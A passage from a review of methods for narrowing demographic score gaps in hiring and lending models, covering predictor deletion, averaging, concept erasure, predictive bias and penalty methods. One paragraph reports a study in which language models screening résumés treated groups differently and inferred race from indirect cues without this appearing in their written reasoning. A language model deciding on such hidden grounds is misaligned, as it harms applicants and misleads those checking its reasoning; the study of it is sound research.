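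Their results do suggest that ordinary batteries often contain tests an employer can do without. Each predictor adds a weight to estimate, and errors in the weights reduce validity among new applicants. In the approximate battery above, the ability test adds 0.008 to validity if the employer knows the best weights. If the employer has to estimate them from 50 employees, a standard approximation gives a validity among new applicants of 0.494 with the test and 0.497 without it, so dropping the test slightly raises validity. But standard algorithms drop predictors that add little to prediction, whatever their group differences, so they keep a useful test with a large gap.

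Machine learning did better when Landers and colleagues gave it answers to individual test items instead of total scores. Several algorithms then predicted consistently better than ordinary regression, especially random forests and elastic net, a form of regression that can set weights to zero. Landers and colleagues expect machine learning to help most with items, text, audio and video. These data also give a developer the most potential substitutes for any one predictor, although the teacher trial shows that even thousands of substitutes don't guarantee a small loss of validity.

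### Adding information before taking it away

Removing a predictor may reduce validity least when the employer first finds something new to measure. Campion, Campion and colleagues, in *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences*, looked for new measures in application forms. They studied 1,828 applicants to the US Air Force's Officer Training School in four samples. Boards of three senior officers rated each applicant using mental ability scores, figures such as college grades, and written accounts of past duties, achievements and goals. Employers collect a lot of writing like this but seldom score it systematically.

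The researchers had software score the text. Adding these scores to the test results and other figures improved prediction of the boards' ratings and reduced racial differences. Together, the predictors correlated 0.60 with the boards' ratings, which is about as closely as human raters agree with each other. Agreement with the boards is a weak standard, because the officers had read the same applications. But the text scores also improved prediction of training performance beyond the ability tests and the boards' ratings.

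Campion cites this study as the exception to the usual tradeoff and contrasts it with attempts to reduce group differences through the algorithm alone. According to the 2025 review, those attempts, including the teacher trial, slightly reduced both adverse impact and validity. That description fits the first few hundred deletions in the teacher data better than the full run, which reduced both a great deal.

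The Air Force researchers added text scores and kept the ability test, so their study doesn't show what would happen if an employer then dropped the test. The formula for the loss in r² implies that dropping it should reduce r² less once the text scores capture some of the same information. It is less certain that the text scores will keep predicting as well, because applicants can now have a language model write their answers. Campion lists the effect of this on written applications among the questions that researchers have barely begun to study.

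## Why can a gap remain after the predictors are gone?

An employer may accept the loss of validity and still find that the gap has hardly changed. Deleting a predictor removes one source of information about group membership, but the retrained model can often get the same information from the remaining predictors.

### How retraining rebuilds a deleted predictor

If managers rate one group lower than another, a model trained on their ratings gives weight to predictors that reveal the group, such as "my husband" in the example from Rottman and colleagues. Deleting the phrase doesn't change the ratings, so the retrained model will give more weight to other phrases that women use more often than men.

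Suppose a sample has equal numbers of men and women, and managers rate men 0.5 standard deviations lower. Two measures of how people talk about their families each differ between men and women by 1 standard deviation. They correlate at 0.6 within each sex and are unrelated to job performance. A regression gives each measure a weight of 0.060, so men score 0.119 points lower on average. Deleting the first measure without retraining would halve the gap to 0.060. Retraining raises the weight on the second measure to 0.100, which makes the gap 0.100, only 16% smaller than the original.

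No single predictor has to reveal much. Rottman and colleagues point out that demographic groups use language differently enough for a person's words alone to give away the group. Suppose that a model has many independent predictors, each with a d of 0.2 and no relation to performance within either group. If the groups are equal in size, the share of the gap in ratings that reappears in the scores is:

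share = D² / (D² + 4)

Here D is the distance between the groups on all the predictors combined, and D² is the number of predictors multiplied by 0.2².

| Predictors left | Predictability of group (AUROC) | Share of the rating gap that reappears in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.998 | 80% |
| 200 | 0.98 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.84 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 9% |

If a developer deletes half of the 400 predictors, two-thirds of the rating gap remains in the scores. These figures assume enough data to estimate every weight accurately. A model can't estimate hundreds of tiny weights well from only a few hundred rated employees, so a large training set makes it easier for the model to infer group membership.

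### Two reasons for the gap that remains

A gap can also remain because the groups differ on something relevant. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, separate this from the use of proxies with an invented example of 50 Black and 50 White defendants. A court wants to predict who will miss a hearing. Of the Black defendants, 80% have a criminal record, compared with 30% of the White defendants. A regression on both race and record gives:

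risk = 0.038 + 0.541 × record + 0.330 × Black

Record and Black are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the court deletes race and refits the model, the weight on having a record rises to 0.708. It rises because 73% of the people with a record are Black, compared with 22% of those without one, so the new weight includes part of the weight that race had.

The alternative is to keep race during training, which holds the weight on the record at 0.541, and then to give everyone the same value for race when calculating scores. With equal numbers of Black and White defendants, that value is 0.5. The example's figures imply these average predictions:

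| Model | Weight on record | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and record | 0.541 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Race deleted | 0.708 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Race used in training, then averaged out | 0.541 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Race and record both deleted | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Of the 0.35 gap that remains after deleting race, 0.08 comes from using the record as a proxy for race. The other 0.27 arises because a larger share of Black defendants have a record and people with records miss more hearings. Deleting the record as well closes the gap, but every defendant then gets the same prediction.

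Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this kind of averaging as an alternative to deletion. They illustrated it with data from the US system that predicts which unemployment claimants are likely to use up their benefits, so that staff can refer them to job-search help. Their method eliminates proxy effects and keeps more predictive accuracy than dropping the disputed variables.

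Averaging helps an employer less if it hires the highest scorers. In the court example, the record is the only predictor left at the scoring stage, so weights of 0.541 and 0.708 produce the same ranking. The lower weight shrinks the gap in points but leaves d unchanged. With several predictors, the ranking can change because those most closely tied to race lose weight relative to the others.

The method also depends on how the model divides the weight between race and its correlates. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021) tests it on US mortgage data with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and finds practical and conceptual difficulties. One difficulty could arise if other inputs predict race so well that the lasso gives race itself a weight of zero. Averaging over race would then change nothing, and the proxies would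 keep their full effect.

Lenders could instead use the prediction most favorable to the applicant. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) tests this on credit decisions. The developer trains a model with the prohibited characteristics included, then changes a denial to an approval wherever one of those characteristics decided the outcome. Two applicants with the same finances get the same decision, and nobody loses an approval. But if one group has lower incomes on average, its approval rate can still be lower.

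Yang and Dobbie don't regard the 0.27 that remains after averaging as unwarranted. They concede that criminal records may partly reflect racial bias in policing, and they know of no systematic way to correct for this. A hiring model has the same problem if it uses past promotions and managers were slower to promote one group. Averaging race out prevents the model from using promotions as a stand-in for race, but it doesn't correct for the slower promotions.

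### Pretrial risk scores

Developers of risk assessments for US courts have long deleted some predictors that correlate with race and kept others. None of the assessments that Yang and Dobbie reviewed used race, and some left out correlates of race too. The Public Safety Assessment, which judges use when deciding whether to release people before trial, leaves out education, socioeconomic status and neighborhood. Virginia dropped employment and marital status from its assessment of nonviolent offenders in 2012. But all these tools kept some measure of the current offense or past crime, which predicts well but is also likely to correlate with race. Yang and Dobbie found no clear principle behind which correlates developers deleted and which they kept.

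They then examined arraignments in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. From about 1.46 million cases, they selected those that continued past the first hearing and in which the defendant was a Black or White man released before trial. That left 264,379 cases involving 180,887 people. The criterion was whether the person missed a later court date.

In these data, every input that common risk assessments use was highly correlated with race. Deleting all of them would have left nothing to predict with, and deleting only some left substantial proxy effects. Yang and Dobbie compared the usual models with the averaging method described above and with a model trained only on White defendants and then applied to everyone. Both alternatives substantially reduced the number of Black defendants the model would detain.

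The sample is far larger than any in the hiring studies, but the model is trained only on the roughly 85% of people whom judges released, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have come to court. Hiring models are likewise trained only on the people an employer hired.

### Removing inputs from a mortgage model

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) tested deleting predictors more directly, using a hypothetical mortgage lender. The data came from real mortgage applications in the Boston area, with more than 40 variables for each borrower. Gillis trained a random forest on 2,000 borrowers to predict default and applied it to another 2,000.

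The model didn't use race, but it still predicted higher risk for minority borrowers. Gillis then deleted the 10 variables most strongly correlated with race and trained the model again. The gap between the median predictions for White and minority borrowers narrowed but didn't close. Part of the narrowing occurred only because a model with fewer inputs makes less varied predictions for all borrowers. Since d divides the gap between groups by the spread of scores, it may have fallen less than the gap in medians.

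Gillis also tested whether the other variables could predict characteristics that lenders are not allowed to use. They predicted whether a borrower was older than the local median with an AUROC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUROC of 0.90. Most of these variables were ones that lenders have long used, so a lender with data on shopping or phone use could probably predict these characteristics more accurately.

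The result is weaker because the lender's defaults were simulated. The dataset records whether lenders denied an application but not whether borrowers later defaulted, so Gillis fitted a model of denials and adjusted it to match published default rates. If the original lenders discriminated, the simulated defaults contain that discrimination, and any model trained on them will predict them more accurately if it can identify minority borrowers. The test shows that a gap can remain after the 10 strongest correlates are deleted, but not how large it would be at a real lender.

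Leaving out race can even widen a gap when the same input means different things for different groups. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally distributed, but minority students face discrimination in college admissions, so not having attended college is weaker evidence of low ability for them. A model without race gives college attendance the same weight for everyone and overstates the risk of minority borrowers. A model with race can weight it differently for each group, which brought the groups' predicted risks closer together in the simulation.

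Removing predictors can also shut out the people it is meant to help. In 2010 about 11% of US adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had records that a common scoring model couldn't use. A lender that uses only traditional inputs has little basis for lending to them. When Gillis limited the simulated lender to a small set of such inputs, its predictions became less accurate. Gillis concludes that regulators should worry less about inputs and run each lender's pricing formula on a common set of hypothetical borrowers, then compare the results by group.

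### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can follow the same logic by comparing finished models. It trains many versions with different inputs or settings, drops those that predict clearly worse, and chooses the one with the smallest gap from the rest. This is often possible because overlapping inputs can replace one another. In the earlier example of 20 equally valid predictors that all correlate with one another at 0.3, dropping any two lowers validity by only about 0.003. There are 190 such pairs, so the lender can choose among 190 models with almost the same accuracy and possibly quite different gaps.

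Choosing the model with the smallest gap also favors models whose gaps are small by chance in the sample. Suppose 100 models all have a true d of 0.30, and the lender measures the gap on 500 people from each group. If the sampling errors were independent, the smallest measured d would be about 0.14. Because all the models score the same people, the errors are related, so the understatement would usually be smaller. The lender can avoid it by measuring the chosen model's gap again on people who weren't included in the search.

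*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, considers this approach harder to apply when two algorithms perform comparably but not identically. It suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how strongly inputs may act as proxies. It would leave plaintiffs to find the less discriminatory model, if they can get data for testing. A separate cap on each input would fail for the reason in the first table, since hundreds of weak proxies could all pass. The cap would have to apply to all the model's inputs together.

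US lenders' incentive to run such searches may be weakening. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) examines the industry's practices just before the current administration began trying to dismantle the fair-lending rules. Those rules rest on four laws, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction.

### Where deletion did close the gap

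The teacher trial is the clearest success, because the Black–White gap nearly disappeared even though 12,285 predictors remained. Rottman and colleagues ranked the predictors again after every round, so a word that took over the role of a deleted one could be deleted later. This helps explain why the remaining predictors didn't recreate the gap. Gillis, by contrast, deleted the 10 variables all at once.

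The procedure also keeps predictors that narrow the gap, and these offset others that widen it. Both kinds contain information about race, so the remaining words may still identify Black applicants even when the score gap is small. If the organization used the same 12,285 predictors to train a model of something else, such as how long teachers stay, the weights would change and a new gap could appear.

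Booth and colleagues' deletions in the mock interviews protect better against this. They removed predictors until a random forest could no longer tell men from women, so a later model of the same kind would have little to infer gender from. Their task was also easier because they had matched the men's and women's average ratings, so knowing an applicant's gender hardly helped the model.

### When the signal is spread across a text model

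Deleting individual columns works worst when every column carries a little of the signal, as is often the case with embeddings such as the RoBERTa columns in the teacher data. Suppose two groups differ by a combined distance of 2 standard deviations, spread evenly over 768 uncorrelated columns. Each column then has a d of only 0.07, so a limit of 0.2 would delete none of them, although together they predict group membership with an AUROC of 0.92. Deleting a tenth of the columns lowers the AUROC to 0.91, and deleting half lowers it to 0.84.

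Rottman and colleagues reported similar results using only the RoBERTa columns, so deleting columns can close a gap in scores even with embeddings. As with words, deletion does this by rebalancing the remaining columns rather than by removing the information about group membership.

Linear concept erasure removes that information more directly. The developer finds the direction in which the groups' averages differ and takes it out of everyone's data, but keeps all the columns. If the columns are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the calculation for each person is:

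x′ = x − g × [g · (x − m)] / (g · g)

Here x is the person's list of numbers, g lists the difference between the groups' averages on each column, and m is the midpoint between those averages. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the columns are correlated, the developer first transforms the data to remove the correlations.

If the groups differ by 0.6 on the first column and 0.8 on the second, someone who is 1 above the midpoint on the first and at the midpoint on the second moves from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). Both groups' averages move to the midpoint, so any linear model trained on the new numbers gives the two groups the same average score, whatever outcome it is trained to predict. The developer needs to know people's groups to calculate g and m, but not to apply the formula to new applicants.

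Erasure can reduce validity much less than deletion does. For a linear model with accurately estimated weights, erasure removes a share d²/D² of the explained variance, where d is the gap in the original scores and D is the distance between the groups on all the predictors combined. The ratio d/D is the within-group correlation between the original score and the direction that the developer erases.

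The formula gives a wide range of values for r when applied to the Black–White gap in the teacher data. If the predictors identified an applicant's race with an AUROC of 0.90, erasure would lower r from 0.556 to about 0.52. If the AUROC were only 0.75, r would fall to about 0.42, the same as after 4,000 deletions. Oddly, equalizing the groups' average scores lowers r less when the groups are easier to tell apart. These are rough figures for a single pair of groups, and nobody appears to have tried erasure on these data. Closing all five gaps would require erasing up to five directions, which would lower r further.

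Erasure can also leave a gap. It equalizes the groups' averages but not the spread or shape of their data, and a random forest can use those differences to tell the groups apart, as it did with the rescaled words in the mock interviews. With 768 columns and few people from the smaller group, the developer will also estimate the direction to erase poorly, so some of the gap will return among new applicants.

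### Language models that judge candidates

Some employers now ask a language model to read a résumé and judge the candidate directly. They then have no table of predictors to delete from, and hiding the candidate's name may not hide the group. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested several commercial and open models on whether to invite candidates to an interview. An instruction not to discriminate, which had seemed to be enough in simple tests, stopped working once they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

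Interview rates then differed by as much as 12% between groups. Any differences favored Black candidates over White candidates and women over men. The models also picked up race from indirect cues, such as the college a candidate had attended, with no sign of this in their written reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks next applied a form of concept erasure to the open models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found the directions for race and gender from a simple set of artificial examples, then moved each résumé's activations to a neutral position along those directions. This brought the differences below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, while largely preserving the models' general performance. An employer can only do this with a model whose internal calculations it can change, which rules out most commercial services.

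Their target was different treatment of otherwise identical candidates, which differs from a gap in average scores. Suppose that 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants hold a certificate that a model rewards with 1 point. Changing the name on a résumé doesn't change its score, so the model passes their kind of test, but Black applicants still score 0.10 points lower on average. Iterative predictor removal would probably drop the certificate from the model.

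The two aims can conflict. In these tests, the models treated Black candidates more favorably than White candidates with the same résumé. In an applicant pool where Black candidates already score lower on average, correcting that difference in treatment would widen the gap in average scores.

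## Does removal make the predictions biased?

Deleting predictors changes a model's scores but not the ratings it is supposed to predict. In the teacher data, White teachers had an average rating of 2.35 and Black teachers 1.98. A model that gives both groups the same average score predicts the same average rating for both, about 2.26 if it were trained on these two groups alone. Its predictions would then be about 0.29 points too high for Black teachers and 0.09 points too low for White teachers. Such systematic errors by group are called predictive bias, and removing predictors can introduce them into a model that had none.

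### Cleary's regression test

The standard check for predictive bias goes back to *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), which examined how well the SAT predicted the grades of Black and White students at three integrated US colleges. At the two eastern colleges, one prediction line fit both groups about equally well. At the third, in the Southwest, the test overpredicted Black students' grades.

Researchers now usually run the test by fitting this regression:

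rating = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group)

The variable "group" is 1 for members of the lower-scoring group and 0 for everyone else. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, people with the same score get the same average rating regardless of group.

If only b₂ differs from zero, the two groups' lines are parallel but have different intercepts. A single line for everyone then overpredicts the lower-scoring group's ratings when b₂ is negative, because its members get lower ratings than other people with the same score, and underpredicts them when b₂ is positive.

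A nonzero b₃ means the slopes differ, so the score is more informative for one group. For example, one more point on the score might go with 0.5 more rating points in one group but only 0.3 in the other. The lines then cross somewhere, and a common line can overpredict a group's ratings at high scores and underpredict them at low scores.

### Estimating bias from three numbers

If the slopes are equal, a developer can estimate the bias without running the regression. Sackett, Zhang and Berry, in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), work from three quantities: the gap in the criterion, the gap in scores, and validity. With both gaps in standard deviations, the approximation is:

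predictive bias = criterion gap − validity × score gap

The last term is the gap in ratings that the scores predict. If one group scores 0.8 standard deviations lower and validity is 0.5, the higher-scoring group's prediction line puts the lower-scoring group's average rating 0.4 standard deviations lower. The predictions are unbiased if the actual gap is also 0.4, but if it is 0.6, the line overpredicts the lower-scoring group's ratings by 0.2.

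A model that starts without bias therefore has a criterion gap equal to its validity multiplied by its score gap. Removal shrinks the score gap and usually lowers validity, so the product falls while the criterion gap stays the same. The difference between them becomes overprediction, which only higher validity could prevent. In the example with no bias, if removal halved the score gap from 0.8 to 0.4, validity would have to double from 0.5 to 1, which is perfect prediction.

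By the same formula, an unbiased model's score gap equals the criterion gap divided by validity. For the teacher data, this is 0.444/0.556, or 0.80. The gap grows as validity falls, so at the validity of 0.418 left after 4,000 deletions, it would be 1.06. Because validity can't exceed 1, any model whose score gap is smaller than the criterion gap will overpredict for the lower-rated group.

### Predictive bias in the teacher trial

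Rottman and colleagues ran the regression test after every 1,000 deletions. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the model overpredicted each group's ratings compared with the highest-rated group in the same category. The second column gives the formula's estimate for Black teachers.

| Predictors removed | Black teachers (formula) | Black teachers (reported) | Latino | Asian | Aged 40 or over | Men |
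|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.287 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.127 | 0.063 |
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.358 | 0.138 | 0.146 | 0.204 | 0.066 |
| 3,000 | 0.39 | 0.399 | 0.160 | 0.149 | 0.240 | 0.062 |
| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.419 | 0.172 | 0.176 | 0.267 | 0.100 |

The first 1,000 deletions caused more than half of the total increase for Black teachers because they shrank the score gap the most. Nearly all of the bias came from intercept differences. After the last deletion, adding ethnicity to the regression explained another 2.2% of the variance in ratings, and slope differences accounted for about 0.1 percentage points of that.

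An overprediction of 0.419 standard deviations is about 0.35 points on the rating scale. After 4,000 deletions, a score one standard deviation higher also corresponded to a rating about 0.42 standard deviations higher. A Black applicant would therefore have needed a score about one standard deviation higher than a White applicant's to have the same expected rating.

For the other groups, the formula gives final values of 0.17 for Asian teachers, 0.14 for Latino teachers, 0.32 for teachers aged 40 or over, and 0.09 for men. The estimate for age is the least accurate. Some error is likely because the rating gaps and score gaps come from different sets of people and because the validity figure combines all the groups.

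When removal overshot and reversed the score gap between men and women, the model overpredicted men's ratings by 0.100, although their actual ratings were only 0.062 below women's.

Multipenalty optimization keeps all the predictors, but at its strongest setting, which nearly closed the score gap, it also overpredicted Black teachers' ratings by 0.419. The overprediction occurs because the score gap closes while the rating gap remains, so switching from removal to another method won't avoid it.

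### What happens when a model trains under a fairness constraint

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, studied algorithms that try to hire the best performers while keeping the adverse impact ratio above a set minimum. They proved that an employer gets the best possible tradeoff by ranking applicants on:

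expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

The model estimates both terms from the applicant's predictors. The number λ is zero if the employer would meet the minimum ratio anyway, and otherwise it is just large enough for the employer to meet that ratio. The second term appears because the employer needs to hire more minority applicants but can't legally use an applicant's group in the score. The best available substitute is a bonus proportional to the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority group.

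Minority applicants get a larger bonus on average, which raises their scores without changing their performance. This can bias the scores even if none of the predictors were biased. The only exceptions are when λ is zero or the predictors contain no information about group membership. The proof already assumes a model flexible enough to learn any pattern and plenty of training data from the applicants' population, so more data or a better algorithm wouldn't remove the bias.

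The bonus can also hurt some minority applicants. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two Black applicants are competing for a job. The first has an expected performance of 0.6 and, based on the predictors, a 10% chance of being Black, for a score of 0.65. The second has an expected performance of 0.5 and a 60% chance of being Black, for a score of 0.80. The second applicant gets the job, even though the first is stronger, because the first applicant's answers or test results look more like those of White applicants.

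Zhang and colleagues then simulated Black and White applicants with scores on five common predictors, including a cognitive ability test and a structured interview. They varied the algorithm, the share of applicants hired, the required impact ratio, the amount of training data, and the size of the group differences. They ran each of the 216 resulting combinations 20 times.

The regression test showed statistically significant predictive bias in 3,871 runs, or 90%. Intercept differences were significant in 83% of runs and slope differences in 11%. The scores typically overpredicted Black applicants' performance. Bias was greatest when the employer hired only the top tenth and required equal selection rates. The choice of algorithm and the amount of training data mattered little. The 90% figure probably overstates the effect of the constraint, because it includes any significant bias that a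 model would have had without one.

In one set of simulations, the employer hired 30% of applicants. When it required an impact ratio of 0.7 or more, over 20% of the minority applicants whom an unconstrained model would have selected were rejected. Bias also appeared in real test results from a Fortune 500 company, although the groups there differed by only 0.11 on the criterion. The bias was smaller than in the simulations, but the slope difference was more noticeable.

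### What carries over to removal

The theorem doesn't apply directly to removal. After deleting predictors, the developer retrains the model only to predict ratings, with no required impact ratio and no bonus. The theorem describes the best possible tradeoff, which removal generally doesn't achieve. Zhang and colleagues also write that a linear model, like the one in the teacher trial, is never biased when its predictors are unbiased.

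A set of predictors can be unbiased together even if one of them is biased on its own. In the earlier example with two predictors, A had a validity of 0.4 and a group difference of 0.8, and B had 0.3 and 0.2. Together they predict a criterion gap of 0.312. If that is the actual gap, the full model is unbiased. Deleting A, the predictor with the large group difference, leaves a predicted gap of only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the model overpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance by about 0.25. Deleting B instead creates almost no bias, because A alone predicts a gap of 0.32.

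Removing a predictor also causes some minority applicants to lose their places. If the cutoff lets half of the higher-scoring group pass, deleting A raises the lower-scoring group's pass rate from 24% to 42%, but about a fifth of those in the lower-scoring group who would have passed with both predictors now fail because their strength was in A. Iterative predictor removal may have a similar effect. It deletes words that favor White applicants and keeps words that favor Black applicants, so a Black applicant whose vocabulary resembles that of White applicants loses credit for some good answers. Rottman and colleagues don't report how many applicants this would affect.

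### If the ratings are biased

Cleary's test assumes the criterion is correct. If raters mark a group down unfairly, a model that perfectly reproduces their ratings passes the test, while one that predicts the group's actual performance fails. Meade and Tonidandel (2015), in *Final Thoughts on Measurement Bias and Differential Prediction*, ask researchers to think harder about the idea of fairness behind the test and the difference between a biased measure and a biased prediction.

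Rottman and colleagues make the same argument about their own results. They write that an increase in differential prediction is desirable if the gap in ratings comes from measurement bias, but less desirable if the gap reflects a real difference in performance, because the scores no longer fully reflect that difference.

The table below uses the formula to estimate how far the teacher model would over- or underpredict Black teachers' actual performance, depending on how much of the 0.444 rating gap comes from unfair raters. The estimates assume that those raters lower every Black teacher's rating by the same amount and that the scores predict performance within each group as well as they predict ratings.

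| Predictors removed | Raters cause none of the gap | Raters cause half | Raters cause all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over by 0.10 | Under by 0.12 | Under by 0.34 |
| 1,000 | Over by 0.27 | Over by 0.05 | Under by 0.17 |
| 2,000 | Over by 0.35 | Over by 0.13 | Under by 0.10 |
| 4,000 | Over by 0.41 | Over by 0.19 | Under by 0.03 |

If the ratings are fair, the original model is the most accurate of the four for Black teachers as a group. If raters cause the whole gap, the original model is badly biased against Black teachers, and 4,000 deletions remove that bias almost entirely. If raters cause half the gap, around 1,000 deletions is best, and 4,000 creates a larger error than the one the developer set out to fix.

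The rating gap could also understate the actual performance gap. In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper (2024) note that some graders may give minority students higher grades than their work deserves. If supervisors did the same in their ratings, the actual gap would be larger than 0.444, and removal would cause more overprediction than the first column shows.

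### Evidence that could separate the two cases

As in the earlier example of unfair raters, the employer needs a measure of performance that doesn't come from the supervisors. For teachers, trained observers could grade lesson transcripts without knowing who taught the lesson. If Black teachers' transcripts scored about 0.44 standard deviations lower, that would support the ratings. If there were no gap, the ratings would look suspect, though only for the parts of teaching that a transcript records. Students' progress is another possible measure, but it also depends on the school and what the students knew beforehand.

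The employer could also compare supervisors who rated the same teachers. If the gap is much larger with some supervisors than with others, the ratings depend partly on the rater, though this doesn't show which supervisors are right. If supervisors answered several specific questions, the employer could also check whether teachers from different groups who do equally well on all but one question get different ratings on the remaining one. This isn't possible with the teacher data, which came from a single question.

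A third explanation is that Black teachers may more often work in schools where anyone would get lower ratings. That could produce a gap even if raters were fair and ability didn't differ. There may be a similar pattern in college admissions, where Black and Hispanic students tend to earn lower first-year grades than admissions tests predict. In *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, Mbekeani and Koretz suggest that this may partly reflect the high schools they attended, if students of every race from those schools do worse than predicted. The employer could check for this by comparing teachers within the same school. If the gap mostly disappeared, it would be a poor reason to give Black applicants lower scores, but a model trained on the raw ratings would still do so.

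### How common is predictive bias before removal?

The effect of removing a predictor also depends on whether the original model was biased, and researchers disagree about how often tests are biased. The traditional view is that tests used in hiring and admissions either show no predictive bias or slightly overpredict the performance of minority groups. On this view, the groups' regression lines may differ in intercept but rarely differ in slope.

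Aguinis and colleagues challenged this in 2010 with a simulation of nearly 16 billion samples. They concluded that Cleary's test often misses slope differences and tends to find intercept differences favoring minority groups where there may be none. Berry and Zhao responded in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (2015) that cognitive ability tests still overpredict Black employees' job performance.

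Random error in the test can create false intercept differences. Suppose two groups differ by 0.8 on a skill, and each point of skill adds 0.5 to performance in both groups, so the performance gap is 0.40. If random error makes up 20% of the test-score variance within each group, each point on the test predicts only 0.40 of performance. The test then predicts a gap of 0.32 and overpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance by 0.08, even though skill affects performance equally in both groups. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) proves more generally that intercepts can differ even when the test and the criterion measure the same thing in both groups. In a 2019 study that Aguinis and Culpepper cite, nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences were no longer significant after correcting for this kind of error.

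Researchers have disagreed about whether cognitive ability tests underpredict or overpredict the job performance of Hispanic applicants. In 2020, Berry and colleagues estimated that the tests underpredict it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Sackett, Zhang and Berry then used 119 studies that each reported all three inputs to the formula, and found that the tests overpredict it by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations. The results differ partly because the earlier study measured validity as the correlation across both groups combined, while the later one used the correlation within the majority group. Corrections for range restriction also contributed to the difference, as they did in the dispute over the tests' validity.

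Dahlke and Sackett (2022) extended the question to combinations of predictors in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*. They concluded that the bias is small and consists of overprediction for underrepresented groups. Aguinis and Culpepper disagree. They compared three models that predicted first-year college grades from SAT scores and high school grades, using data on students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. The model in which both intercepts and slopes differed between groups fit best in all 247 Black–White samples and all 264 Latino–White samples. That consistency is surprising, because the Black–White samples had only about 120 Black students each on average, too few to detect a small slope difference reliably. The comparison also shows only that the groups' regression lines differ, not by how much or in which direction. Aguinis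 and Culpepper reply that even a small underprediction matters to an applicant who is rejected because of it.

If a model underpredicts a group's performance, removing predictors can reduce the bias. With a criterion gap of 0.2, a validity of 0.5 and a score gap of 0.8, the model underpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance by 0.2. Cutting the score gap to 0.4 with no loss of validity would eliminate the bias, and cutting it further would make the model overpredict the group's performance. A developer can find where to stop by repeating Cleary's test after each round of deletions, provided that the ratings are fair.

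## Do other methods close the same gap at a lower cost?

Closing a score gap causes about the same overprediction with any method, so the methods differ mainly in how much they reduce validity. Removal either keeps a predictor or drops it, while other methods keep every predictor and change its weight, or change the training data. In the teacher data, changing the weights reduced validity about half as much as removal did.

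### A penalty for group differences

Multipenalty optimization, which Rottman and colleagues developed, adds a term for group differences to the two things that ridge regression already keeps small, the prediction errors and the weights:

total cost = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + αΣwⱼ² + βΣ(mₖ − m)²

Here yᵢ is a person's rating, ŷᵢ is the model's score for that person, and wⱼ is the weight on predictor j. The average score in group k is mₖ, and the average for everyone is m. The developer chooses α, which controls the penalty on large weights, and β, which controls the penalty on group differences. Setting β to 0 gives the original model.

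Suppose White applicants average 2.3 points, Black applicants 2.0, and the two groups together 2.2. The group term is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Halving the gap cuts the term to 0.0125. Squaring makes the largest gaps count most, so a small β acts mainly on them. Squaring also means a gap in either direction increases the term, which discourages a reversal like the one between men and women after 4,000 deletions.

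For each β, exactly one set of weights gives the lowest total cost:

w = (XᵀX + αI + βΣzₖzₖᵀ)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is the table of predictors for the rated people, y is the list of their ratings, and I is the identity matrix. Each zₖ lists the difference between group k's average and the overall average on each predictor. The developer solves the equation for several values of β, plots validity against the gap, and picks a point on the curve. Rottman and colleagues suggest starting with seven values between 0.1 and 100, so the developer trains seven models instead of the 41 they needed for removal.

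The printed formula probably leaves out a scaling step. The squared errors of about 9,500 rated people add up to thousands, while the squared group differences add up to less than 1, so a β of 1 should have little effect. But in the trial, a β of 1 cut the Black–White gap by 61%. A developer who copies the formula may need to divide the first two terms by the number of people, or use a much larger β.

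### Half the loss of validity

Rottman and colleagues used the same training and test sets for both methods. The penalty gave these results on the test set, with each gap in standard deviations:

| β | Validity (r) | Black applicants below White | Latino below White | Asian below White | Aged 40 or over below younger | Men below women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.227 | 0.289 | 0.515 | 0.065 |
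| 0.1 | 0.553 | 0.530 | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.411 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.412 | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.301 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.240 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.128 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 0.484 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.018 |

The fairest comparison is between models with the same Black–White gap. The first two penalty figures below are interpolated between neighboring values of β.

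| Black–White gap | Validity after removal | Validity with the penalty | Lost by removal | Lost by the penalty |
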